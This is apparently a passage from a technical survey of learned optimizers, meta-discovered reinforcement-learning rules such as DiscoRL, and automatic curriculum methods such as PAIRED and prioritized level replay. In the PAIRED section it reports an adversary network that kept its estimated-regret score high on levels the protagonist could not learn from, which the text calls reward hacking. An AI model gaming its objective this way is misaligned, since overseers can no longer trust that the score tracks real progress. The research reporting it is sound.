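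Celo2's network has two layers of eight units. Celo2 normalizes the network's inputs, as earlier designs did, and also its output, dividing all the changes in a weight matrix by their root-mean-square size. The learning rate therefore sets how far the matrix moves, whatever the scale of the raw output. Before that division, Celo2 orthogonalizes the update, a step taken from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. A raw update to a matrix often has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and orthogonalizing it makes them all about equally strong.

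The meta-training tasks were four sets of pictures, such as digits and items of clothing, shrunk to 8×8 pixels. Runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, and the score was the average loss. The researchers used a variant of evolution strategies that updates the optimizer every 50 steps without restarting the run. They also multiplied each model's initial parameters by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so that the optimizer would not depend on one scale. On a small language model, leaving out this rescaling raised the loss on held-back text from 3.81 to 4.42, and leaving out the output normalization raised it to 3.96. (Both tests used a simpler version without orthogonalization.)

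Celo2 trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the models in its meta-training, and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW. VeLO did not transfer to this model, and Moudgil and colleagues put VeLO's limit at 600 million parameters. On an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, Celo2 did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO plateaued at much lower returns.

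In the language experiments, Celo2 combined its learned rule with Adam for some of the parameters, Muon's orthogonalization, and a standard learning-rate schedule. The best evidence of what the learned rule contributes is a comparison with Muon on a language model of 124 million parameters. One version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing the learned network's output instead of the momentum. Its final loss was 3.3559, against 3.3564 for Muon. The default version did slightly worse than Muon, at 3.3679. The learned rule therefore matched a very good hand-designed one, which is impressive for a network trained on small images, but this comparison shows no real gain over it.

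### ELO

Huang and colleagues (July 2026) argue that such meta-training wastes compute. Every inner run starts from random parameters, so the outer loop keeps training the optimizer on the first steps long after it handles them well, and trains it little on the later steps, where runs tend to fail. Their method, Efficient Long-Horizon Learning (ELO), saves the state at which a run reached its lowest loss. With probability 0.8, the next run continues from a saved state.

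An untrained optimizer does badly in these late stages and produces very noisy meta-gradients. ELO therefore begins by having it imitate a hand-designed expert. If $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training, the outer loop minimizes

$$(1-\alpha_t)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + \alpha_t\,L_{\text{task}}.$$

The imitation loss compares the direction and size of the two optimizers' steps. By the end, only the task loss counts, so the learned optimizer can in principle surpass its teacher. Muon was the best teacher for Celo2.

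Retraining Celo2 in this way took under seven GPU-hours, and the resulting optimizer beat both AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters. The researchers had used the 124-million-parameter model's loss to choose the probability of 0.8, so that result is not a clean test on an unseen task. An evaluation task that needed less compute had favoured 0.1. At 1.3 billion parameters, the retrained optimizer still beat AdamW and the original Celo2, but Muon beat all three. Huang and colleagues conclude that their optimizers transfer across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. They suspect that four tiny image tasks are too narrow a set for meta-training, but they lacked the resources to test larger ones.

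The advantage of some hand-designed optimizers also shrinks as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the speed-up of Muon and similar methods over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They also attributed many inflated claims about new optimizers to comparisons with optimizers that had been tuned less.

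### Lion, an optimizer found as a program

Researchers can also search for an optimizer written as a few lines of code. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started from the code of AdamW and repeatedly inserted, deleted or altered single statements, using 45 mathematical functions. They kept a population of 1,000 programs. In each cycle, they drew two programs at random, and a mutated copy of the better one replaced the oldest program in the population. They scored each program by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes and measuring the model's performance on held-back data. The starting point mattered, since in a separate test none of two million randomly generated programs was as good as AdamW. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

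The winning program, after the researchers had simplified it, became Lion:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\big(\operatorname{sign}(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g) + \lambda\theta\big), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)g,$$

with $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.99$ and weight decay $\lambda$. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by exactly $\alpha$, up or down. The evolved code arrived at this by a small change to Adam. Where Adam divides by the root of an average of past squared gradients, the new program divided a number by the root of its own square, which leaves only its sign. Lion therefore needs to store one average per parameter instead of two.

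Chen and colleagues found that their searches eventually overfit the search tasks. When they tested the best programs on a task about 500 times larger, performance eventually began to fall while the search score kept rising. This happened early in half of 50 searches. The searches that overfit late produced the optimizers that transferred best, so the researchers used a series of larger tasks to choose the final program.

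Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the compute needed to train others by up to a factor of five. It had no statistically significant advantage over AdamW on some large language datasets.

### Use in large training runs

Google has used Lion in production, in the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The evidence suggests that optimizers in the form of neural networks have not been widely adopted. Huang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that hand-designed optimizers remain the dominant choice in practice. In language-model training, the recent competition has been between AdamW and Muon, both designed by people. According to *NVIDIA Megatron Boosts LLM Training With Muon Optimizer* (Anderson, 2026), developers used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open models. NVIDIA reported that Muon reduced the rate of useful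 computation on Kimi K2 by only about 2% compared with AdamW. Companies do not always disclose how they train their best models, so some may be using learned optimizers.

### Short-horizon bias

VeLO took so much compute partly because its outer loop ran each inner training run to completion. Most searches stop the inner run early, which leads to learning rates that are too small, an effect that Wu and colleagues found and named short-horizon bias.

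Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(0.001)y^2$. The $x$ direction is steep and the $y$ direction is nearly flat. Training starts at $x=1$ and $y\approx 45$, where $x$ contributes 0.5 to the loss and $y$ contributes 1. Each gradient for $x$ also contains random noise with standard deviation 1. The expected loss for two fixed learning rates is then:

| Learning rate | After 20 steps | After 2,000 steps |
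|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.30 |

With the larger rate, noise keeps $x$ fluctuating, which adds 0.17 to the loss at any stage. The smaller rate quickly reduces these fluctuations, so its loss is lower at step 20. But it hardly moves $y$, where most of the remaining loss lies, and after 2,000 steps its loss is more than twice that of the larger rate. Using 0.5 for most of the run and switching to 0.1 for the last 20 steps is better still, with a loss of 0.17, but a search that stops at step 20 cannot discover this.

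Wu and colleagues did the same kind of analysis with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A schedule that optimized the learning rate and momentum one step at a time ended with a loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings ended at 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 ended at 4.25. This last schedule made almost no progress in the steep directions for the first 50 steps, so it would have looked poor in a short test. Without noise, the step-by-step schedule did as well as the one optimized for step 250. The bias occurs only with both noise and directions of very different steepness, and training a neural network usually involves both.

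They then fitted learning-rate schedules for a real network that classified handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the schedule chosen on 100-step runs gave a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the one chosen on 20,000-step runs. The difference in classification error was smaller.

The designers wanted a low loss at the end of a long run, but they had only enough compute to use the loss after a short run as the meta-objective. A better search does not fix this mismatch. Wu and colleagues noticed that a weak search sometimes got stuck at learning rates that happened to work well, and that a stronger search would move away from them and make the final models worse. Celo2 avoids part of the problem because people still choose its learning rate.

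### Bootstrapped meta-learning

One way to look further ahead without calculating meta-gradients through a longer run is to let the learner's own later progress serve as the target. This is the idea of Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*. The model first takes $K$ steps under the learned rule and arrives at $\theta_K$. It then takes $L-1$ more steps under the same rule, followed by one ordinary gradient step on the designers' loss. The result is a target $\tilde\theta$, which the method treats as fixed. The outer loop adjusts $\eta$ to bring $\theta_K$ closer to it:

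$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \beta\,\nabla_\eta\, D\big(\tilde\theta,\ \theta_K(\eta)\big).$$

The learned rule should now achieve in $K$ steps what previously took $K+L$. The meta-gradient runs back through only the first $K$ steps, so the extra $L$ steps take little compute. $D$ can compare the models' outputs, such as their action probabilities, which is often more informative than measuring the distance between their parameters.

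Flennerhag and colleagues tested this on an agent that played 57 Atari games and used meta-gradients to adjust the settings of its own loss as it learned. With the original meta-objective, which looked one update ahead, the agent's median score was about 350% on a scale where 100% is human performance. A bootstrapped target one step further ahead raised the score to about 500%. A target four steps further ahead, together with a second matching term and a changed training setting, raised it to about 610%. Only about 30% of the total gain came from looking further ahead. The rest came from how the method built the target's final step and measured the distance to it.

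Four extra updates are also very few compared with a whole training run, so the method reduces short-horizon bias but does not remove it. DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule discovered by meta-gradients in 2025, still used a window of only 20 updates.

The final ordinary gradient step turned out to be essential. When Flennerhag and colleagues let the learned rule produce the whole target, meta-training could break down, and they concluded that "some grounding is necessary". This could happen because a rule that never changes the model would match that target perfectly.

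## Reinforcement-learning rules discovered by meta-training

In reinforcement learning, the reward in the training games can provide the grounding that Flennerhag and colleagues found necessary, while a network determines almost everything else the agent learns from. Google DeepMind has built two learning rules that work this way, Learned Policy Gradient in 2020 and DiscoRL in 2025. Both go further than the learned losses described earlier because meta-training also discovers what the agents should predict.

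### Learned Policy Gradient

Learned Policy Gradient, a rule by Oh and colleagues, beat A2C on most of the tasks it was trained on. At each step, the agent outputs a policy $\pi$ and a prediction vector $y$ of 30 numbers that add up to one. After every 20 steps, an LSTM processes those steps in reverse order. Its inputs at each step are the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the action taken, and the prediction vectors for the current and next states.

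The backward order suits the problem because the return from step $t$ is $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, so a network that starts at the end can compute it by updating a single number. However, episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps, so a segment often ended long before all the rewards had arrived. Information about those later rewards was available only from the prediction vector at the end of the segment, and the rule had to learn both to store it there and to use it.

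For each step, the LSTM outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big].$$

The first term makes the action more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second moves the prediction towards its target. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. A2C has almost the same form, with the advantage in place of $\hat\pi$ and an estimated return as the prediction target. The researchers left what to predict and how to use it to the search, but they fixed in advance that there would be a policy and a prediction vector, each with its own target.

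The researchers used 15 small environments for meta-training. In ten of them, agents collected objects on a grid. In the other five, the first action determined a reward that arrived up to 50 steps later. The rule has no information about which environment it is in, so targets that are the right size for one may be too large for another. A separate procedure therefore used the returns of earlier lifetimes (a lifetime is one agent's whole training run) to choose the learning rate and $\alpha_y$ for each environment. The outer loop also penalized large targets and overly certain predictions. Meta-training tended to become very unstable when they removed any of these measures.

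One variant learned only $\hat\pi$ and used an ordinary value function for its predictions. Meta-training was stable even without the extra penalties, but the resulting rule was much worse than the full one and not clearly better than A2C. Most of the gain therefore came from the discovered predictions. These also contained more information than an ordinary value function. Although the agents used a discount factor of 0.995, a small network could recover values for discount factors as low as 0.9 from the predictions, but not from a single value estimate. Nothing guaranteed that the predictions would converge, but in tests on 128 grid worlds, two random starting points led to almost the same predictions.

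Oh and colleagues then trained new agents with this rule on 57 Atari games. The agents scored above human level on 14 of them, even though the rule had been discovered on toy problems. The test was not entirely independent, because the researchers had chosen the final rule and its settings by their performance on two of the games, Breakout and Boxing. They also used a standard hand-designed aid, subtracting a learned baseline from $\hat\pi$, which improved the results slightly. Transfer improved as they added training environments, and the ones with delayed rewards helped most.

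### The parts of DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced the toy problems with complex games in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. They also brought back the value function that Learned Policy Gradient had done without. A DiscoRL agent has five outputs:

| Output | Content | Source of its target |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi(s)$ | Probability of each action | Learned rule |
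| $y(s)$ | Prediction about the state, with no preset meaning | Learned rule |
| $z(s,a)$ | Prediction about the state and an action, with no preset meaning | Learned rule |
| $q(s,a)$ | Expected return after an action | Hand-written formula |
| $p(s,a)$ | The agent's policy one step after an action | The policy the agent then has |

The learned rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, with two kinds of memory. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes a recurrent network with 256 units that processes each stretch of experience, and another with 128 units that carries information from one agent update to the next over the agent's lifetime. The second lets the rule treat a new agent differently from an experienced one. The inputs include rewards, action probabilities, predictions and advantages, but not the game's screen, so the same weights can train agents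 with different observations, numbers of actions and network designs. A third-party copy of the released rule, *disco-103* (Asystemoffields), lists 754,778 weights, whereas people and language models usually write such rules in a few lines of code.

The agent minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)+D(\hat z,z_\theta)\big]+L_q+L_p,$$

where $D$ is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence and the agent treats the targets as constants. $L_q$ and $L_p$ train the value function and the prediction of the next policy. The value target uses bootstrapping and corrects for changes in the policy since the agent stored the experience. To cope with large differences in reward, the formula compresses big numbers, so that a value of 1,000 becomes about 32.

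### Targets and scalar losses

The loss networks described earlier returned one number, and the model learned by descending its gradient. A network that supplies a target for each of the model's outputs can also produce updates that are not the gradient of any single loss, such as those used in ordinary temporal-difference learning.

Suppose state $A$ gives no reward and always leads to state $B$, which gives reward $r$ and ends the episode. Temporal-difference learning moves the two value estimates in the directions

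$$g_A=\gamma V_B-V_A,\qquad g_B=r-V_B.$$

If the updates $g_A$ and $g_B$ were both slopes of the same smooth loss, the effect of $V_B$ on $g_A$ would equal the effect of $V_A$ on $g_B$, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. The first effect is $\gamma$ and the second is zero, so no such loss exists. Gradient descent on the sum of the squared errors, $\tfrac12(\gamma V_B-V_A)^2+\tfrac12(r-V_B)^2$, would also pull $V_B$ towards $V_A/\gamma$, so a poor estimate for the earlier state would distort the estimate for the later one. A rule that outputs targets can return $\gamma V_B$ and $r$ directly.

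Designers can get the same effect from a scalar loss by blocking its gradient through certain terms, but they have to choose the terms. With targets, the search can find its own form of bootstrapping. However, no single quantity has to decrease during training, and the updates could in principle cycle or diverge.

### Discovery on 57 and 103 games

In the outer loop, hundreds of agents learned in parallel, each in its own environment, and all used the same meta-network. It started with random weights, so at first the agents learned nothing useful. After some updates, the outer loop used the agents' returns to calculate the meta-gradient:

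$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\Big].$$

Computing the derivative $\partial\theta/\partial\eta$ requires differentiating back through 20 agent updates. Each update already contains a gradient, so this involves gradients of gradients, which take a lot of memory. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such calculations that reduced memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25%.

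Agents had lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps before new ones replaced them, so the population could include new and experienced agents at the same time, although each meta-gradient covered only a tiny part of a lifetime. Meta-gradients also differ in size between games. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) follows DiscoRL's procedure with random neural networks as the games. It limits the size of each agent's meta-gradient and converts it into an Adam step before averaging. This prevents a few games from dominating the average.

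Meta-training the first rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games took 64 hours on 1,024 TPUv3 cores. New agents trained with the rule scored 13.86 on the same games, higher than the score for any earlier rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Because the rule was discovered on these games, evidence that it is a general algorithm has to come from other games.

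Oh and colleagues therefore tested Disco57 on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then discovered a second rule, Disco103, by meta-training on both sets and the Atari games, which took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. They tested both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles), none of which had been used in meta-training. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods. It also worked for agents with larger networks and more experience than those used in discovery.

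The rules improved with more experience and with more numerous, varied and complex training environments. Lehman's (2025) commentary on the work, *AI that develops its own algorithms*, also notes that performance scaled with the number of distinct environments. More experience can't fully explain the advance over Learned Policy Gradient. According to Gaspard, Disco57 reached its best version after about 34 billion steps, only about three times the 10 billion used for the earlier rule. Training that rule took just one day on 16 cores of an older chip, so most of the extra compute probably went into learning from images with much larger networks.

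In Learned Policy Gradient, the predictions came to resemble a value function. DiscoRL's agents already had a value function, and their predictions captured other information, such as upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's policy would soon be. These predictions serve as new surrogate objectives, and the rule also bootstraps from them, so predictions at later steps affect the targets for earlier ones.

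### How Disco103 does on small agents

Google DeepMind released Disco103's weights, so others can test it under different conditions. Gaspard compared it with DQN, a hand-designed method from the 2010s that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The agents had small networks and took 4 million steps in each game. In the four Atari games, they read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of its screen. The table gives final returns averaged over five agents per method.

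| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar lander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 had the higher average on two of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents. On Breakout, it scored barely higher than a rule with random weights, which scored 1.4, even though Disco103's meta-training included the screen version of this game. Gaspard's results don't contradict the published Atari results, because the agents in those trained on images for up to 200 million steps. Gaspard's results suggest that the rule's advantage depends on agents and training lengths closer to those used to discover it. Disco103 used one learning rate for all six tasks, and a better choice might have raised some of its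 scores.

### What people fixed

The search had a lot of freedom in how agents learn, but people still defined success. They chose the games, and the outer loop adjusted the rule to raise the reward that each game's designers had defined. They also chose the discount factor, which is 0.997 in Luo's reference settings, so a reward 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. The value function and the prediction of the next policy have hand-written definitions. People also chose the lengths of the agents' lifetimes, the regularizers that kept discovery stable, and the outputs for which the rule could set targets.

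*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) describes the replacement of handcrafted algorithms by meta-learned rules as a foundational milestone on the way to recursive self-improvement. DiscoRL is at most a small part of such self-improvement, because a hand-designed outer loop discovers the rule, using a hand-designed optimizer, and neither gets better as the rule improves. Once discovery ends, the rule's weights stay fixed. More environments led to better rules, but people had to supply those environments.

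Open-ended self-improvement would also require a way to set new goals once the old ones were met, which DiscoRL lacks. The results support the more modest forecast by Oh and colleagues that automated methods may in future lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Disco103 usefully differs from the evolved losses that had no access to reward because it takes reward as an input, so the goal is not fixed in its weights. When Luo reversed the sign of the rewards partway through training, agents trained with Disco103 ended close to the best possible score under the new rewards. Agents trained with A2C did the same, as expected of an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

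### Adaptation when the task changes

In a September 2026 study, Luo examined how well agents trained with Disco103 recover from changes and what the rule's long-term memory contributes. Luo translated the rule into another programming framework, checked the calculations against the original, and tested it mainly on very small games. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. After 87,000 steps on an 8×8 grid, Luo either reversed the actions or moved the reward, then continued training for another 87,000 steps, with 18 runs per condition.

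At first, Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN. But both methods store past experience and train on it repeatedly, and DQN's store was over three times as large. It could hold 100,000 steps, so when the task changed it contained 87,000 steps from the old task, which outnumbered the new ones until 50,000 more steps had passed. Luo repeated the comparison with DQN's store cut to the size of Disco103's, and again with a large store that was emptied when the task changed. The table gives Disco103's lead in average score after the change, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

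| DQN's store of experience | Lead after actions reversed | Lead after reward moved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | +0.52 | +0.48 |
| 28,672 steps, as for Disco103 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| 100,000 steps, emptied at the change | −0.32 | −0.09 |

All six differences are statistically significant. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from how much old experience DQN kept, rather than from the learned rule. An agent that gets no warning of a change can't know when to empty its store, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. In that row, DQN does slightly better when the actions are reversed, and Disco103 does slightly better when the reward moves. Disco103 was also more reliable after the reward moved, which the averages don't show. All 18 of its runs reached a score of 0.9 at some point, compared with 4 of 18 DQN runs with the smaller store and 6 of 18 with the emptied one.

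The long-term memory helped Disco103 handle rewards of unusual size. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change which policy is best, but it changes the numbers the rule works with. With its memory intact, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 on Catch for every multiplier tested between 0.001 and 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule reached 0.8 only with multipliers of 1 or more. The lower limit is uncertain, because another set of equally long runs at 0.001, on different hardware, averaged only 0.68.

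The rule seems to store most of the useful information in its memory early on. On a larger version of Catch, agents scored 0.97 with the memory working normally, 0.95 with it frozen after 400 updates, and 0.79 with it held at zero throughout.

Disco103 had no clear advantage in exploration. In DeepSea, a test in which a single long sequence of actions leads to the reward, it solved the 12-step version in 12 of 15 runs, while A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. None of the three reliably solved longer versions. On tasks without breaks between episodes, Disco103 beat DQN on one and lost on another.

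The study's main limitation is that it provides little evidence about the kind of agents DiscoRL was developed for. Luo also trained agents on the full Atari game Pong, but all 30 runs stayed near the lowest possible score. After a million steps, the network's first layer did not respond to any of 18 test screens. Since the published agents learned successfully from Atari images, Luo's set-up and small training budget probably caused the failure.

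### Learning alongside partners

Disco103 was meta-trained in environments with a single learner. When a partner is also learning, the environment keeps changing in response to the agent's actions. In November 2026, Luo and Li reported over 1,800 training and evaluation runs on such tasks, the main ones with 12 sets of matched random starting points. They mostly compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. In a first test on three simple tasks, MAPPO had the higher return in all 24 comparisons.

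In navigation, one of the main tasks, two robots have to reach their own goals. In short runs, training with Disco103 raised a team's return by 1.07. Luo and Li then paired one trained robot with the untrained version of its partner, and the return was 0.12 lower than before training. The team had improved because the partner had learned and the two had adjusted to each other, while the robot had become slightly worse at working with the untrained partner.

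With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO in team return, 1.83 to 1.74. The difference was significant in one statistical test and narrowly missed significance in another ($p=0.053$). But both robots reached their goals in only 68% of episodes, against 95% for MAPPO. With unfamiliar partners, the figures were 46% and 95%. Luo and Li suggest that Disco103's teams settled into positions that kept the distances small without both robots arriving.

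In another task, two robots keep formation in the wind, and one can shield the other. Luo and Li compared partners that learned from the shared experience with partners that learned in a separate copy of the world. Averaged over training, the return with Disco103 was 0.31 when the partner learned from shared experience and −0.44 when it learned separately. With MAPPO, the returns were about 0.46 and 0.45. When Luo and Li made the shielding stronger, Disco103's disadvantage in separate training grew steadily, which they call a scaling law. But even with no shielding, the gap between Disco103's two results was 0.47, so shielding explains only part of it.

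In Overcooked, two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. When each method played with its training partner, MAPPO scored 18.5 and Disco103 scored 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, Disco103 scored 10.0 and MAPPO scored 3.0. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO's cooks had learned rigid habits that worked only with each other. When paired with unfamiliar partners, they and their partners blocked each other 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103.

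But before any training, when they acted almost at random, the two kinds of agent had scored 13.3 and 12.8 with the same partners, so training made both of them worse teammates. Some of the partners were competent scripted cooks, which scored about 64 with an untrained agent, 47 with Disco103 and 11 with MAPPO. Disco103 may have done less harm partly because it had learned less. That can't be the full explanation, because agents trained with a learned optimizer called OPEN had learned even less, scoring 0.1 in their own teams, yet their score with unfamiliar partners fell by twice as much as Disco103's.

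Luo and Li also removed the loss on the auxiliary predictions. The agents' policies then lost randomness too early in training, so the predictions seem to help exploration. They also report that with a learning partner these predictions became almost uniform, and therefore nearly uninformative. The evidence for this is hard to interpret because they give the maximum entropy of a 600-way prediction as 8.485, when the correct figure is $\ln 600\approx 6.4$.

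An obvious remedy is to continue the meta-training with partners present. Luo and Li tried this on 24 copies of the rule, with little success. In navigation, the original rule raised agents' returns with unfamiliar partners by 0.06 to 0.10, while the adapted rules raised them by 0.01 to 0.05. Short-horizon bias may be the cause, since lifetimes in the additional meta-training lasted only 128 steps. Luo and Li also adapted another 48 rules over four lifetimes each. They report that the weights changed substantially, but this doesn't show that the rules improved.

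In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead discovered a rule from scratch among other learners. They used small games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After every match, the rule changes the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. Meta-gradients through two learners at once tend to explode, so the researchers added random noise to the rule's changes and reinforced those that led to higher returns later in the agent's lifetime.

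In tournaments against established methods, the rule had the highest average score, although it received no information about its opponents' policies, rewards or learning rules. The meta-objective was the agent's own return over its lifetime, except when the rule played against a copy of itself, as it did in 40% of the initial meta-training. Each copy then received the average of the two returns, so the copies cooperated partly because the designers scored them as a team.

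## How the training environments are chosen

A search for a learning rule can select only for abilities that improve performance on the meta-training tasks. If every reward in those tasks arrives immediately, the meta-gradient will not train the rule to link a reward to an action taken fifty steps earlier. Training on more environments improved DiscoRL, and including tasks with delayed rewards helped Learned Policy Gradient. In their 2020 work on Learned Policy Gradient, Oh and colleagues suggested that researchers may shift from writing algorithms to building sets of environments if automatic discovery of learning rules succeeds.

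Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, thought the 2020 evidence on environments was limited because it came from only three sets, which differed in both size and kind. To separate these effects, they drew grid worlds at random from one distribution, meta-trained Learned Policy Gradient on sets of different sizes, and tested the resulting rules on four MinAtar games. Larger sets gave better rules. They then tried five grid worlds that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand to include random events and long delays between action and reward. The rule discovered on these five did better than one discovered on 64 random grid worlds and, on the game Asterix, better than one discovered on 1,024.

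A few well-chosen tasks can be as useful as many random ones, but someone has to know what makes a task informative. Jackson and colleagues wanted a program to find informative tasks during meta-training, and they took their method from research on training single agents.

### Unsupervised environment design

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer supplies an environment with some parts left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A level is a complete setting, $\phi$, of the open parts. An automatic procedure decides which levels the agent trains on and can change its choice as the agent learns.

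The simplest procedure picks levels at random. But random blocks rarely form a maze, so an agent trained this way gets little practice at navigating one. Another procedure trains an adversary, a second learner that builds levels and scores higher when the agent's return is lower. The adversary can then do best by walling off the goal. The agent scores zero on such a level whatever it does, so it learns nothing from it.

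Dennis and colleagues instead had the adversary maximize regret. If $V_\phi(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ on level $\phi$, the regret is

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\phi)=\max_{\pi'}V_\phi(\pi')-V_\phi(\pi).$$

A level whose goal is walled off has zero regret because no policy could have done better. A level the agent has mastered also has zero regret. Only levels that are solvable but not yet mastered have high regret.

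The three procedures correspond to old rules in decision theory for choosing when the probabilities are unknown: treat all cases as equally likely (Laplace), prepare for the lowest payoff (Wald), or minimize the largest regret (Savage). Dennis and colleagues proved that a policy that minimizes its largest regret succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and that the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. The other two rules do not guarantee this.

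### PAIRED

The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. An adversary builds a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play it. The estimated regret is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary's reward is highest on the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, so the levels should become harder gradually.

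On a hand-designed labyrinth that the agents had never seen, PAIRED's protagonists reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents trained against the return-minimizing adversary did so in 10%, and agents trained on random levels never did. On a harder maze, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none.

PAIRED is hard to train, though. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the maze environment, the adversary has to set more than 169 parameters before it gets any feedback. It also describes a car-racing task in which the antagonist got ahead early. The adversary settled on simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, and after 5 million steps the protagonist still failed on plain round tracks. The adversary's score, the estimated regret, stayed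 high although the protagonist was learning almost nothing from the levels, which is a form of reward hacking. Mediratta and colleagues improved PAIRED by encouraging more varied behaviour and by having the protagonist imitate the antagonist.

### Prioritized level replay

A program can also choose among random levels instead of learning to build them. In *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), the program scores a level after each episode by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates. The errors are small on levels the agent has no chance of solving, because its value estimates correctly predict failure, and on levels it has mastered. They tend to be largest on levels the agent is just beginning to solve.

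The method sometimes draws a new level and otherwise replays an old one. It replays level $i$ with probability

$$P_i=(1-\rho)\,\frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j}+\rho\,\frac{c-c_i}{\sum_j (c-c_j)},\qquad h_i=\Big(\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

The level with the highest score has rank 1. With $\beta=1$ and three stored levels, the first term alone would replay them 55%, 27% and 18% of the time. The second term favours levels that the agent has not played recently. Here $c$ is the number of episodes so far and $c_i$ is the episode in which level $i$ was last played. Without this term, a level with an old, low score might never be replayed, even if the agent could now learn from it. The method significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 ProcGen games. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the same scheme to choose levels to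 replay.

The original method had no theory behind it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, supplied one by treating the replay procedure as another regret-maximizing adversary. Oddly, their analysis implied that the agent should be scored on new random levels but should not learn from them. If training then reaches an equilibrium, and the scores are true regrets, the agent's largest regret is as small as possible. Agents that learned only from replayed levels also did better on unseen mazes and racing tracks, although they trained on less data.

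### Errors in the regret estimates

The scores are usually estimates of regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the two most common estimates on a simulated robot that has to find its way around obstacles. One was based on value errors and the other on the best return so far on the level. Neither reliably picked out levels that the robot solved only some of the time, and much of the training went to levels it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect poor value estimates, since the robot sees little of its surroundings. In simpler settings where they could calculate true regret, using it to choose levels worked well.

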